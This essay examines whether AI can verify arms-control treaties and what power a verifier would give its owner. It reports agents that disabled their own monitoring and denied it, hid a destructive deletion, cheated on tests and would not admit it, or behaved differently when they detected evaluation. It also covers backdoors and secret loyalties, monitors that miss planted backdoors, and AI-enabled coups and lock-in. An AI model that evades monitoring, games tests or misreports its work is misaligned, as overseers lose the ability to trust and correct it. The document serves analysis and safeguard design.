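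The researchers conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard cryptographic assumptions. This holds for testers who can only submit inputs to a model and observe its outputs, but the researchers did not prove that a modern image network or language model can hide a backdoor from someone who examines its weights. The proofs also don't cover every backdoor a state might plant. The researchers think that backdoors made by adding misleading examples to the training data would probably leave detectable traces.

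Examining the weights sometimes works. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a specially trained model with the same neuron before that training. This helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had planted. The method needs an earlier version of the model, so it would be most useful to rivals who adapted a model that both already trusted.

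The cheating state also has to get the trigger into the model's input. It controls every pixel of a document it submits, but sunlight, haze and sensor noise change the fine detail in its rival's satellite pictures. A trigger for those pictures would probably have to be coarser, such as a painted pattern, which analysts might notice. Backdoors like those Goldwasser and colleagues describe are therefore a bigger threat to software that reads declarations and laboratory records than to software that counts bombers.

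Rivals could also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Training the delivered model a little further may not be enough, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that a builder can make the signature backdoor survive this. Adding random noise to every input can scramble a finely tuned trigger, but only if the user knows roughly how large the trigger is. Very heavy noise would make the model useless. A builder who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it, so the user should at least choose the amount after the builder has handed over the model.

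### What 30,000 successful tests would show

Testing works much better for ordinary errors. If a model makes no mistake in *n* independent trials, the highest failure rate *p* that is consistent with this result at 95% confidence is given by

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 30,000 trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000.

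But the trials have to be independent. If the 30,000 pictures show only 30 air bases, and the model tends to get either all or none of a base's pictures right, the test is closer to 30 trials. The failure rate could then be almost 1 in 10.

The limit also applies only to inputs like those in the test. If a backdoor responds to one 64-bit code, a random input has about a 1 in 18 billion billion chance of containing it. Trying every code at a million a second would take about 585,000 years. A model with this backdoor could easily pass 30,000 trials and still fail every time the cheating state used the code.

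General models may also detect that they are being tested. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* describes an Anthropic tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. According to the tool, the model registered "this is an evaluation" on 26% of the problems in a coding test but in less than 1% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test results will overstate its reliability.

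The tool's readings of a model's internal activity may be wrong. Anthropic trains one copy of the model to describe the activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. A close reconstruction suggests that the description contains real information, but researchers cannot directly check whether it is accurate because they do not know what the activity represents. Even so, inspectors would be wise to mix disguised test cases into an agent's ordinary work, because a separate exercise about invented countries would probably be easy to recognise as a test.

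### How well today's models behave

An aligned AI system pursues the goals it was meant to have, even when nobody is watching. One measurable part of alignment is whether an agent does its tasks honestly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and two of Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

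*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

The best result, 0.8%, is good for an office assistant but 80 times as high as 1 in 10,000. An agent that cheated at this rate in verification work would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 cases. Nobody knows whether the rate would carry over to such work. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the worry that such cheating could be a sign of worse behaviour when more is at stake. InternetUA cites some evidence for this, an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went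 on to misbehave more seriously.

Other test results are less favourable. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. An inspector therefore cannot rely on an agent's own account of whether it did the work properly.

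The results also depend heavily on the test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, a slightly older relative of Gray Swan's best performer, made unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The attacks were simulated, and AISI had switched off the filters meant to block them, so the test measured what the model would attempt rather than what users would normally see.

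In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the agents might merely have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation. A verification agent that did the same could destroy the record auditors would need after a disputed finding. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report from the same month on unintended actions by its own models.

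Developers are also finding it harder to see why a model acts as it does. Many models write out their reasoning, which people or other software can check for signs of trouble. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that these checks may catch less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has therefore shifted from trying to understand networks completely to building tools that help with safety now. Some of these tools already support monitors that the company uses, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The team also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", since attempts to shape a model's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

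In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), by contrast, AI agents developed training methods against ten known problems, including deception. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

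Progress on known problems matters less to rivals than to a company's ordinary customers. Chen and colleagues could reduce deception because public tests measure it, but no such test exists for whether a model would protect its builder in the one case that decides a treaty dispute.

### Training a model together

Rivals might trust a model more if they had trained it together. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman thought the United States and China could fairly easily come to trust the same AI adviser once AI was a mature technology, because each country could train its own model from textbook knowledge. For now, he considered it very difficult to be sure that a foreign model had no hidden trigger. Russia and China face a similar problem with Windows, since their experts can search it for deliberate flaws but cannot be sure of finding them all.

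Rob Wiblin, the host, suggested that both sides could inspect all the training data and then retrain the model from scratch to confirm they got the same weights. Shulman called this too optimistic, because people have hidden deliberate flaws even in software whose source code anyone can read. But it would help, since a cheater would have to keep more records consistent and would have more chances to slip up.

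Wiblin's procedure would not detect the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues built with tampered random numbers, because the other side would reproduce the backdoor when it repeated the training with the same numbers. The two sides should therefore generate the numbers together. Each would choose a secret number at random and commit to it by sending the other a hash of it. Both would then reveal their numbers, add them and keep the last digits. As long as one side had chosen honestly, the other could not steer the result, though it could force a new draw by refusing to reveal its number.

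Joint training is realistic for a narrow classifier. If the training set contained 50,000 labelled pictures, one person could look at each for ten seconds and finish in about 140 hours. General models learn from trillions of tokens (word fragments), and a person reading five tokens a second would need more than 6,000 years to read one trillion. *AI Integrity* notes that this scale makes it difficult to trace a bias to particular training examples, or to remove it without making the model less capable.

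Some small classifiers also depend on a large model. Euratom's camera software, for instance, trains its classifiers on top of a vision network already trained on other pictures. A backdoor in that network could affect every classifier built on it, so rivals would have to train the network together too, or choose one that neither could have influenced.

After training, both sides should freeze the weights and check their hash before each use, so that nobody can replace the model unnoticed. Publishing the weights would let outside experts examine them. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that testers who cannot see inside a model cannot detect a backdoor based on digital signatures, but the proof does not cover testers who have the weights. Publication would also let a cheating state practise deceiving the model on its own copy.

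Cooperation on the tools also carries risks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that research on verification mechanisms is particularly suitable for joint work, but warns that one side could use such work to plant backdoors in shared infrastructure. A country with a large lead in AI may also refuse to share its best model because, as Shulman points out, the model's weights may be the source of its bargaining power.

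### Rival models that fail together

Each side could instead build its own model and compare the answers. A backdoor in one side's model would not affect the other's, and the two models would not both be built to favor the same side. Shulman argues that when people with opposing interests train models separately and get the same answer, their agreement is credible to outsiders. Agreement among scientists of different religions about when the dinosaurs lived is persuasive in a similar way.

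Agreement between the two models is weaker evidence against ordinary errors. Two teams that use the same public satellite images will have the same few examples of mobile launchers. If those launchers are all parked on concrete, both models may learn to associate launchers with concrete and miss one in a forest. The models may also pick up the same mistakes if the teams start from the same open model or train on text that another model wrote. The second model would then catch few of the violations that the first one missed.

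A state can exploit such blind spots. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that pictures altered to fool one neural network often fooled others trained separately. A state could therefore test a disguise on its own model and have some reason to expect it to work on its rival's.

Rival models can share the same faults too. Gray Swan found cheating in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although the companies compete and train their models separately. If both sides' agents tended to skip tedious records, their matching reports that a search found nothing suspicious would be weak evidence of compliance.

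The sides could make their models more independent by training them on different evidence. Each side has secret pictures of the other's weapons that the other's model could not have been trained on.

### Whether alignment has to come first

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that existing verification tools rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, inspectors used neutron measurements to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The paper argues that there is no comparable test for harmful behaviour in AI, and that methods for examining a network's internal workings do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. Its subject is limits on military AI, but an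 AI used to judge a rival's secrets would also lack such evidence.

The opposing view is that people do not need to trust a tool if they can check the pictures or records it flags, even if the model is loyal to a foreign government. Shulman applies the same idea to harder questions. It is often easier to check an argument than to find it, so a state could use a weaker model it trusts to cross-examine a stronger one it does not. Shulman cites an early experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which GPT-4 tried to insert backdoors into computer programs. The researchers' checks caught only some of them.

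This argument is convincing for alarms but much less so for clean results. When a model flags nothing, the analyst has no evidence to check. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged material would help only a little. If a backdoor hid 20 incriminating pictures among 100,000 unflagged ones, an analyst who looked at a random 1,000 would have only about an 18% chance of seeing even one of the 20.

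The harm a disloyal model can do depends on whether the inspecting party checks less because it has the AI. If the party keeps its inspectors and other sources, a disloyal model may fail to help but does little harm, and the leads it provides are still useful. If the party sends fewer inspectors because the model reports nothing, it is relying on the model's honesty, even though people check every alarm. This reliance can develop gradually with a general model that reads millions of documents, since nobody else will read most of them.

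Rivals could reasonably rely on a narrow classifier after joint training, tests on both countries' weapons and regular trials with staged violations. They would need evidence that a general agent searches as thoroughly when the result would embarrass its builder as when it would not. They could test this by giving both sides' agents the same disguised case several times, changing only which country was under suspicion. A difference in the results would be good evidence of bias, but equal results would not rule out bias that appears only in cases the testers did not think of.

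## Would a verification system give its owner dangerous power?

Even a verification AI that worked perfectly would give power to whoever controlled it. The owner could use its data to aim missiles, extend the monitoring from weapons plants to ordinary people, or decide which violations other governments hear about. The military danger is the most immediate, because the satellites and software that count mobile missile launchers can also help find them in a war. The other dangers depend mostly on what governments add to the monitoring, such as a mandate to watch everyone or armed forces that act on the AI's findings.

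### When counting launchers helps to destroy them

A state deters a nuclear attack by being able to retaliate, so enough of its weapons must survive a first strike. States protect them in hardened silos or hide them on submarines and mobile launchers. The political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) argue that protecting an arsenal has become much harder because accurate missiles threaten silos and remote sensing makes hidden weapons easier to find. Newer nuclear states in East Asia, South Asia and the Middle East depend heavily on mobile missiles, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016).

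A country has been able to track a rival's hidden weapons before. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet as saying that for part of the Cold War the United States could identify Soviet submarines by hull number, in port or at sea. The United States never attacked the submarines, but the Soviet Union also had many missiles on land.

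Igor Morić, co-author of the plan for inspections without inspectors, studied this problem in a 2023 paper on "overhead transparency", the growing ability to watch the ground from orbit. In slides based on that work, Morić estimates that commercial radar satellites can image an average place in the northern hemisphere at least every two hours, at a resolution of 5 metres. Morić expects that it may soon be possible to locate mobile launchers, but argues that defeating them is much harder. An attacker would have to destroy every launcher at the same time, using more than one warhead on each, and also hit the silos, bombers, submarines and command posts. Morić concludes that the United States does not have enough weapons to do this, and that any real chance of retaliation would deter an attack.

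This argument is stronger for large arsenals than for small ones. If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others, the chance that none of 100 launchers survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. With 10 launchers, it is 60%. If the attacker's chance against each launcher rises to 99%, those figures become 37% and 90%. They could be higher if the launchers shared a weakness, such as a radio that the attacker can locate.

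Morić's argument is also weaker in a crisis. A small chance of retaliation should deter a leader who could otherwise have peace, but a leader who expects to be attacked anyway may think striking first is the lesser evil. Hersman, Younis and colleagues warn that collecting certain information can encourage leaders to strike first. It can also lead the other side to disperse its nuclear weapons for safety, which may look like preparation for war. Morić acknowledges that miscalculation is the greatest danger, and adds that leaders could not check an AI's errors fast enough in a crisis.

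Dispersal is also when tracking matters most. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, points out that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, so a surprise attack could hit them there without any tracking. An attacker would therefore learn little from a treaty that displays launchers at known bases, but a great deal from one that follows them on patrol.

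Better information can also calm a rivalry. In the mid-1950s the Soviet Union fooled American observers by flying the same bombers past twice at an air show, and Washington worried about a "bomber gap". US spy satellites later showed that Soviet forces were much weaker than feared. By June 1964 the satellites had photographed all 25 Soviet long-range missile complexes. But they also showed how few Soviet weapons could reach the United States, and Morić links this exposure to the escalation that ended in the Cuban missile crisis.

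*Transparency, Ambiguity, and Prospects for New International Commitments in the Nuclear Realm* (Oliker, Staerk and colleagues) says that full transparency could in theory be good for stability, but by this it means transparency about plans and budgets as well as weapons. A treaty monitor would mostly show where the weapons are, which would help an attacker more than it would reassure a government about its rival's intentions.

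A state being watched can respond. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, expect the new technologies to threaten mobile weapons but also to give states new ways to deceive an adversary, detect an attack and communicate with their forces. A state can hide its launchers in tunnels or city traffic and deploy decoys. Jamming or blinding the satellites would be riskier, because the other side might mistake it for the start of an attack. It would also break the rule against interfering with verification.

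### Delay, coarser data and sharing

A delay in releasing the data would protect launchers that keep moving. If a launcher can drive at speed *v* in any direction, the information is *t* hours old when the warheads arrive, and each warhead destroys launchers within a distance *r*, the attacker needs roughly

number of warheads ≈ (v × t / r)²

to cover everywhere the launcher could be. Suppose the launcher drives at 30 km/h and a warhead destroys launchers within 3 km. With live tracking and a missile that flies for half an hour, the attacker needs about 25 warheads per launcher. If the pictures are an hour old when the missile takes off, it needs 225, and if they are a day old, about 60,000.

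The real numbers would be lower because launchers keep to roads and firm ground. An attacker whose missiles could receive new coordinates in flight would also need far fewer. A delay does not protect a launcher that stays parked under the same trees all day.

A delay of a few days usually does little harm to verification, because a picture of a crane at a silo is still evidence a week later. But crews could add hundreds of warheads to existing missiles within weeks, so a long delay would use up much of the time the other side has to react. The delay would also apply only to the shared system. A country with its own spy satellites would still have live pictures, and a delay could at most keep the treaty from making those pictures more useful.

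Coarser pictures hide details of a weapon's design, but any picture sharp enough to show a launcher also shows where it is. To protect the location, the system would have to release only a total for each base or region. Morić and Korda suggest a partial version, in which all the launchers at a base carry the same simple marking, so inspectors could count them but not follow any one launcher from month to month. Morić and Korda would also send the time and place of each display through secure channels and keep the viewing window short, so that other countries could not easily watch. But the less the system releases, the less the other side can check. If the other side receives only a total, it has to trust the software that produced it.

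Sharing the same images with both sides prevents either from gaining a private advantage through the treaty. Publishing them would also show a third country where to aim. Morić warns that public images can increase the pressure on leaders in a crisis and leave them less room for a face-saving compromise.

The training data may be a bigger danger than any single picture. If states supplied labelled pictures of their launchers to train a verifier AI, a rival could use them to train software that searches forest roads for the launchers in wartime. Morić lists AI and years of stored observations among the tools for finding launchers. The states could keep the labelled pictures and the trained model on a jointly guarded computer that releases only totals. They could also leave mobile launchers out of the training data and have people count them, which would be slower but would not give either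 side a ready-made launcher detector.

### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom asks what would happen if a future invention let almost anyone cause mass destruction. Atomic bombs need uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead build a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Some people would do it, and no government could remove all the glass and metal from the world.

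The Vulnerable World Hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. Bostrom defines devastation as at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output for over a decade. Three features of today's world create the danger:

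- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom then argues that the milder remedies are not enough. Stopping all research would be unrealistic and ruinous. Deterrence does not work on people who don't mind being caught. Even halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether it would take thousands of such people or only one to devastate the world with a new weapon. That leaves extremely effective policing and, for dangers that come from states, effective global governance.

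Bostrom illustrates such policing with a hypothetical "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and human officers look at anything suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output.

Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true or that the world should build this system, and he concedes that it poses serious dangers. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views. People who knew that everything they did was recorded might become timid and conventional. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no other country left to show that people could live better.

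### Replies to Bostrom

One reply comes from Hanson (2018), who doubts in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. There is no agreed way to settle this, since the hypothesis concerns inventions that nobody has made. Bostrom thinks it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but that does not show that it is probably true.

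Bostrom argues that governments may be too late if they wait for a specific danger before building such a system, because the warning might come only hours or days ahead and the surveillance would take years to set up. The world could build it early and leave it mostly unused, but he admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a later ruler would only have to switch on. As protection, he proposes structured transparency, with several independent parties having to approve each use.

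People who accept Bostrom's reasoning still have to weigh one unknown risk against another. Suppose there is a 5% chance that such a weapon will devastate the world, and universal surveillance would cut that by 2.5 percentage points. If the surveillance also raised the chance of a lasting and equally terrible tyranny by 3 points, it would do more harm than good. Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. That is possible, but a government could use the same argument to justify almost any expansion of its powers.

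False alarms are a further problem. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if they could and can't be deterred, which would be at least 8,000 people worldwide. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000, it would flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every real plotter. Even if it caught 99.9% of the plotters, about 8 would escape. That might be tolerable if each could destroy a city, but not if one could start a pandemic that killed billions.

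### Watching sites and watching people

Bostrom's case for surveillance is weakest when applied to governments, the main subject of arms control. Better control over citizens does not stop a government that wants to strike first, and Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on highly effective states. For such dangers, his vulnerable world hypothesis supports weapons inspections and a way to settle disputes between governments, neither of which requires watching private citizens.

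A verifier that monitors a few hundred declared sites is very different from the Panopticon. Governments have agreed to the monitoring, the staff know the cameras are there, and the cameras point at casks and doors. Extending it to another hundred reactors would not turn it into a system for watching a population.

The search for undeclared sites comes closer to giving the system's owner dangerous power. A database of who works where, built to find a hidden biological weapons programme, would also show a repressive government which of its scientists have foreign contacts. A verifier could reduce this risk by storing the number of specialists at each institute instead of their names, but it might then miss several experts on one pathogen moving to the same supposed vaccine plant.

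Bostrom also supports narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories, better tracking of key materials, and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. These would cover thousands of laboratory workers and customers rather than the whole population. They would miss dangers in fields that nobody thought to monitor, but a government can adopt them without deciding whether his vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

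### Could its controllers use it to seize power?

Today even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. They describe three ways it could help a small group seize a state. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI better than any human expert at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

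The argument assumes that AI surpasses the best human experts in these fields, and the first two routes also require governments or armies to use it widely. Smaller groups may become dangerous sooner. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos* argues that as hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos spread, it will take fewer people to disrupt a country at a critical moment.

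Much of the concern about AI helping a leader seize power does not apply to a treaty monitor that can only report. The monitor does not command soldiers or replace civil servants, so even one openly designed to serve a single leader would not give that leader an army. A classifier that counts bombers also lacks the ability to plan a coup.

Exclusive access is a more serious problem. A verifier that searched many countries' records could reveal which bases are short of guards and which laboratories have poor security. Whoever controlled it could pass this information to an ally or use it for blackmail. A general model with access to government networks might also be able to attack them. Running the verifier on an isolated computer and releasing only brief verdicts would remove most of the owner's advantage.

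If other countries had reduced their own intelligence work because they relied on the verification system, a group that controlled it could let a friendly government build forbidden weapons unnoticed, or invent a violation to justify a war. This power comes from other governments' dependence on the system, so those governments can limit it by keeping their own satellites and analysts.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers and that no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Using several suppliers also suits a verification system, though it creates more disagreements to resolve. The limit on one person's control becomes relevant if governments connect the system to weapons.

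### Could it enforce a ban for ever?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, consider a danger that could last much longer. They assume the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years. One of their examples is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

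The argument has three parts. First, computers can store a detailed description of the institution's goals and keep it free of errors, with copies in many places. Second, the institution can stop its AI from drifting from those goals. In a difficult case, it could consult a fresh copy of the original AI or take a majority vote among many copies. Third, if the institution has overwhelming economic and military power, it can defeat anyone who tries to change it.

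These steps would remove many of the things that have ended past regimes, such as the death of rulers, rebellion and foreign invasion. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need an annual risk of collapse below about one in a million, which no human government has come close to achieving. Finnveden and colleagues claim that such stability would be feasible with AGI, not that it is likely, and they assume that the alignment problem will have been solved. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that many of the technologies for making institutions last could arrive in quick succession if AI causes very rapid progress.

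A monitor without enforcement powers fails the third condition because it cannot defend itself. The usual problem with arms control institutions is that they end too easily, since states can stop cooperating, as Russia did with New START and Iran did with the IAEA.

But such a monitor could become part of a stronger institution. Finnveden and colleagues note that a dominant institution would need enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, which is what a treaty monitor is designed to provide. A country with overwhelming military power could take over the monitor and use it to keep all its rivals disarmed. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower imposing such a system would in theory be enough. Davidson and colleagues add that even rulers of only one country might secure their position through a permanent treaty against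 outside interference.

A smaller kind of lock-in could come from the software. Rivals have good reasons to freeze a verifier AI after they have tested it, but freezing it also fixes its interpretation of the treaty. A model trained in 2026 might not recognise a weapon invented in 2040. If updating the model required every member's consent, a country that benefited from the gap could block the update.

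### Limits on the verifier

Each of the main safeguards removes a different power from the verifier or its owner, and each has a cost.

| Safeguard | Power it removes | Cost to detection or speed |
|---|---|---|
| Limited scope | Watching citizens or collecting unrelated secrets | Hidden sites are harder to find |
| Several owners | One government's private use of the system | A cheating state's friends can delay or block a search |
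| Separate detection and enforcement | Turning an alarm directly into punishment | A violator gains time before anyone acts |
| Open records | Making secret searches and suppressing findings | A cheating state learns where the verifier looks |
| Expiry dates | Keeping the system after its purpose has ended | Monitoring may lapse |
| Right to withdraw | Monitoring a state against its will | A state can leave just before it builds weapons |

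If a verification system has several owners, it matters a great deal how many of them must approve each search. Suppose five countries control the system, and each independently approves 90% of proper searches but only 20% of improper ones. If all five must agree, they block nearly every improper search but also 41% of the proper ones. If three are enough, 99% of proper searches go ahead, as do about 6% of improper ones. A majority rule therefore looks better, unless three of the five are close allies who effectively vote together.

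Separating detection from enforcement is the most important way to keep a verification system from gaining power over the countries it monitors. The IAEA's board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a punishment. This process is slow and often unfair, since those members can protect their friends. It also doesn't restrain a country that acts alone, as Israel did when it attacked Iran in June 2025. The separation limits only what the monitor can do, so a government with its own air force can still act on the monitor's report.

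The verifier could log every search and who requested it, let auditors from several countries read the log immediately, and publish it a year later. The delay would keep cheating states from learning about current searches. Records that reveal where mobile launchers go would have to stay confidential for longer.

Expiry dates work better for the software and the data than for the treaty. New START's end left the United States and Russia with no agreed monitoring. Members of a new agreement could keep the treaty in force but require a vote every few years to keep using the model. They could also delete detailed images after a set time, but they should keep the basic counts because analysts need a baseline.

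A right to withdraw is the safeguard that weakens detection most. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Members could make this right harder to exploit by agreeing that inspectors keep access to any nuclear material a state acquired while it belonged to the treaty, though a state that has decided to leave might well refuse them access. Morić and Korda would make leaving easy, because they think states will join more readily if they can get out. If the AI only reports what it finds, the weaker detection seems acceptable, since a state's departure is itself a warning. If an agreement ever gave an AI the means to enforce its own findings, members would need a right to leave that the AI could not block.
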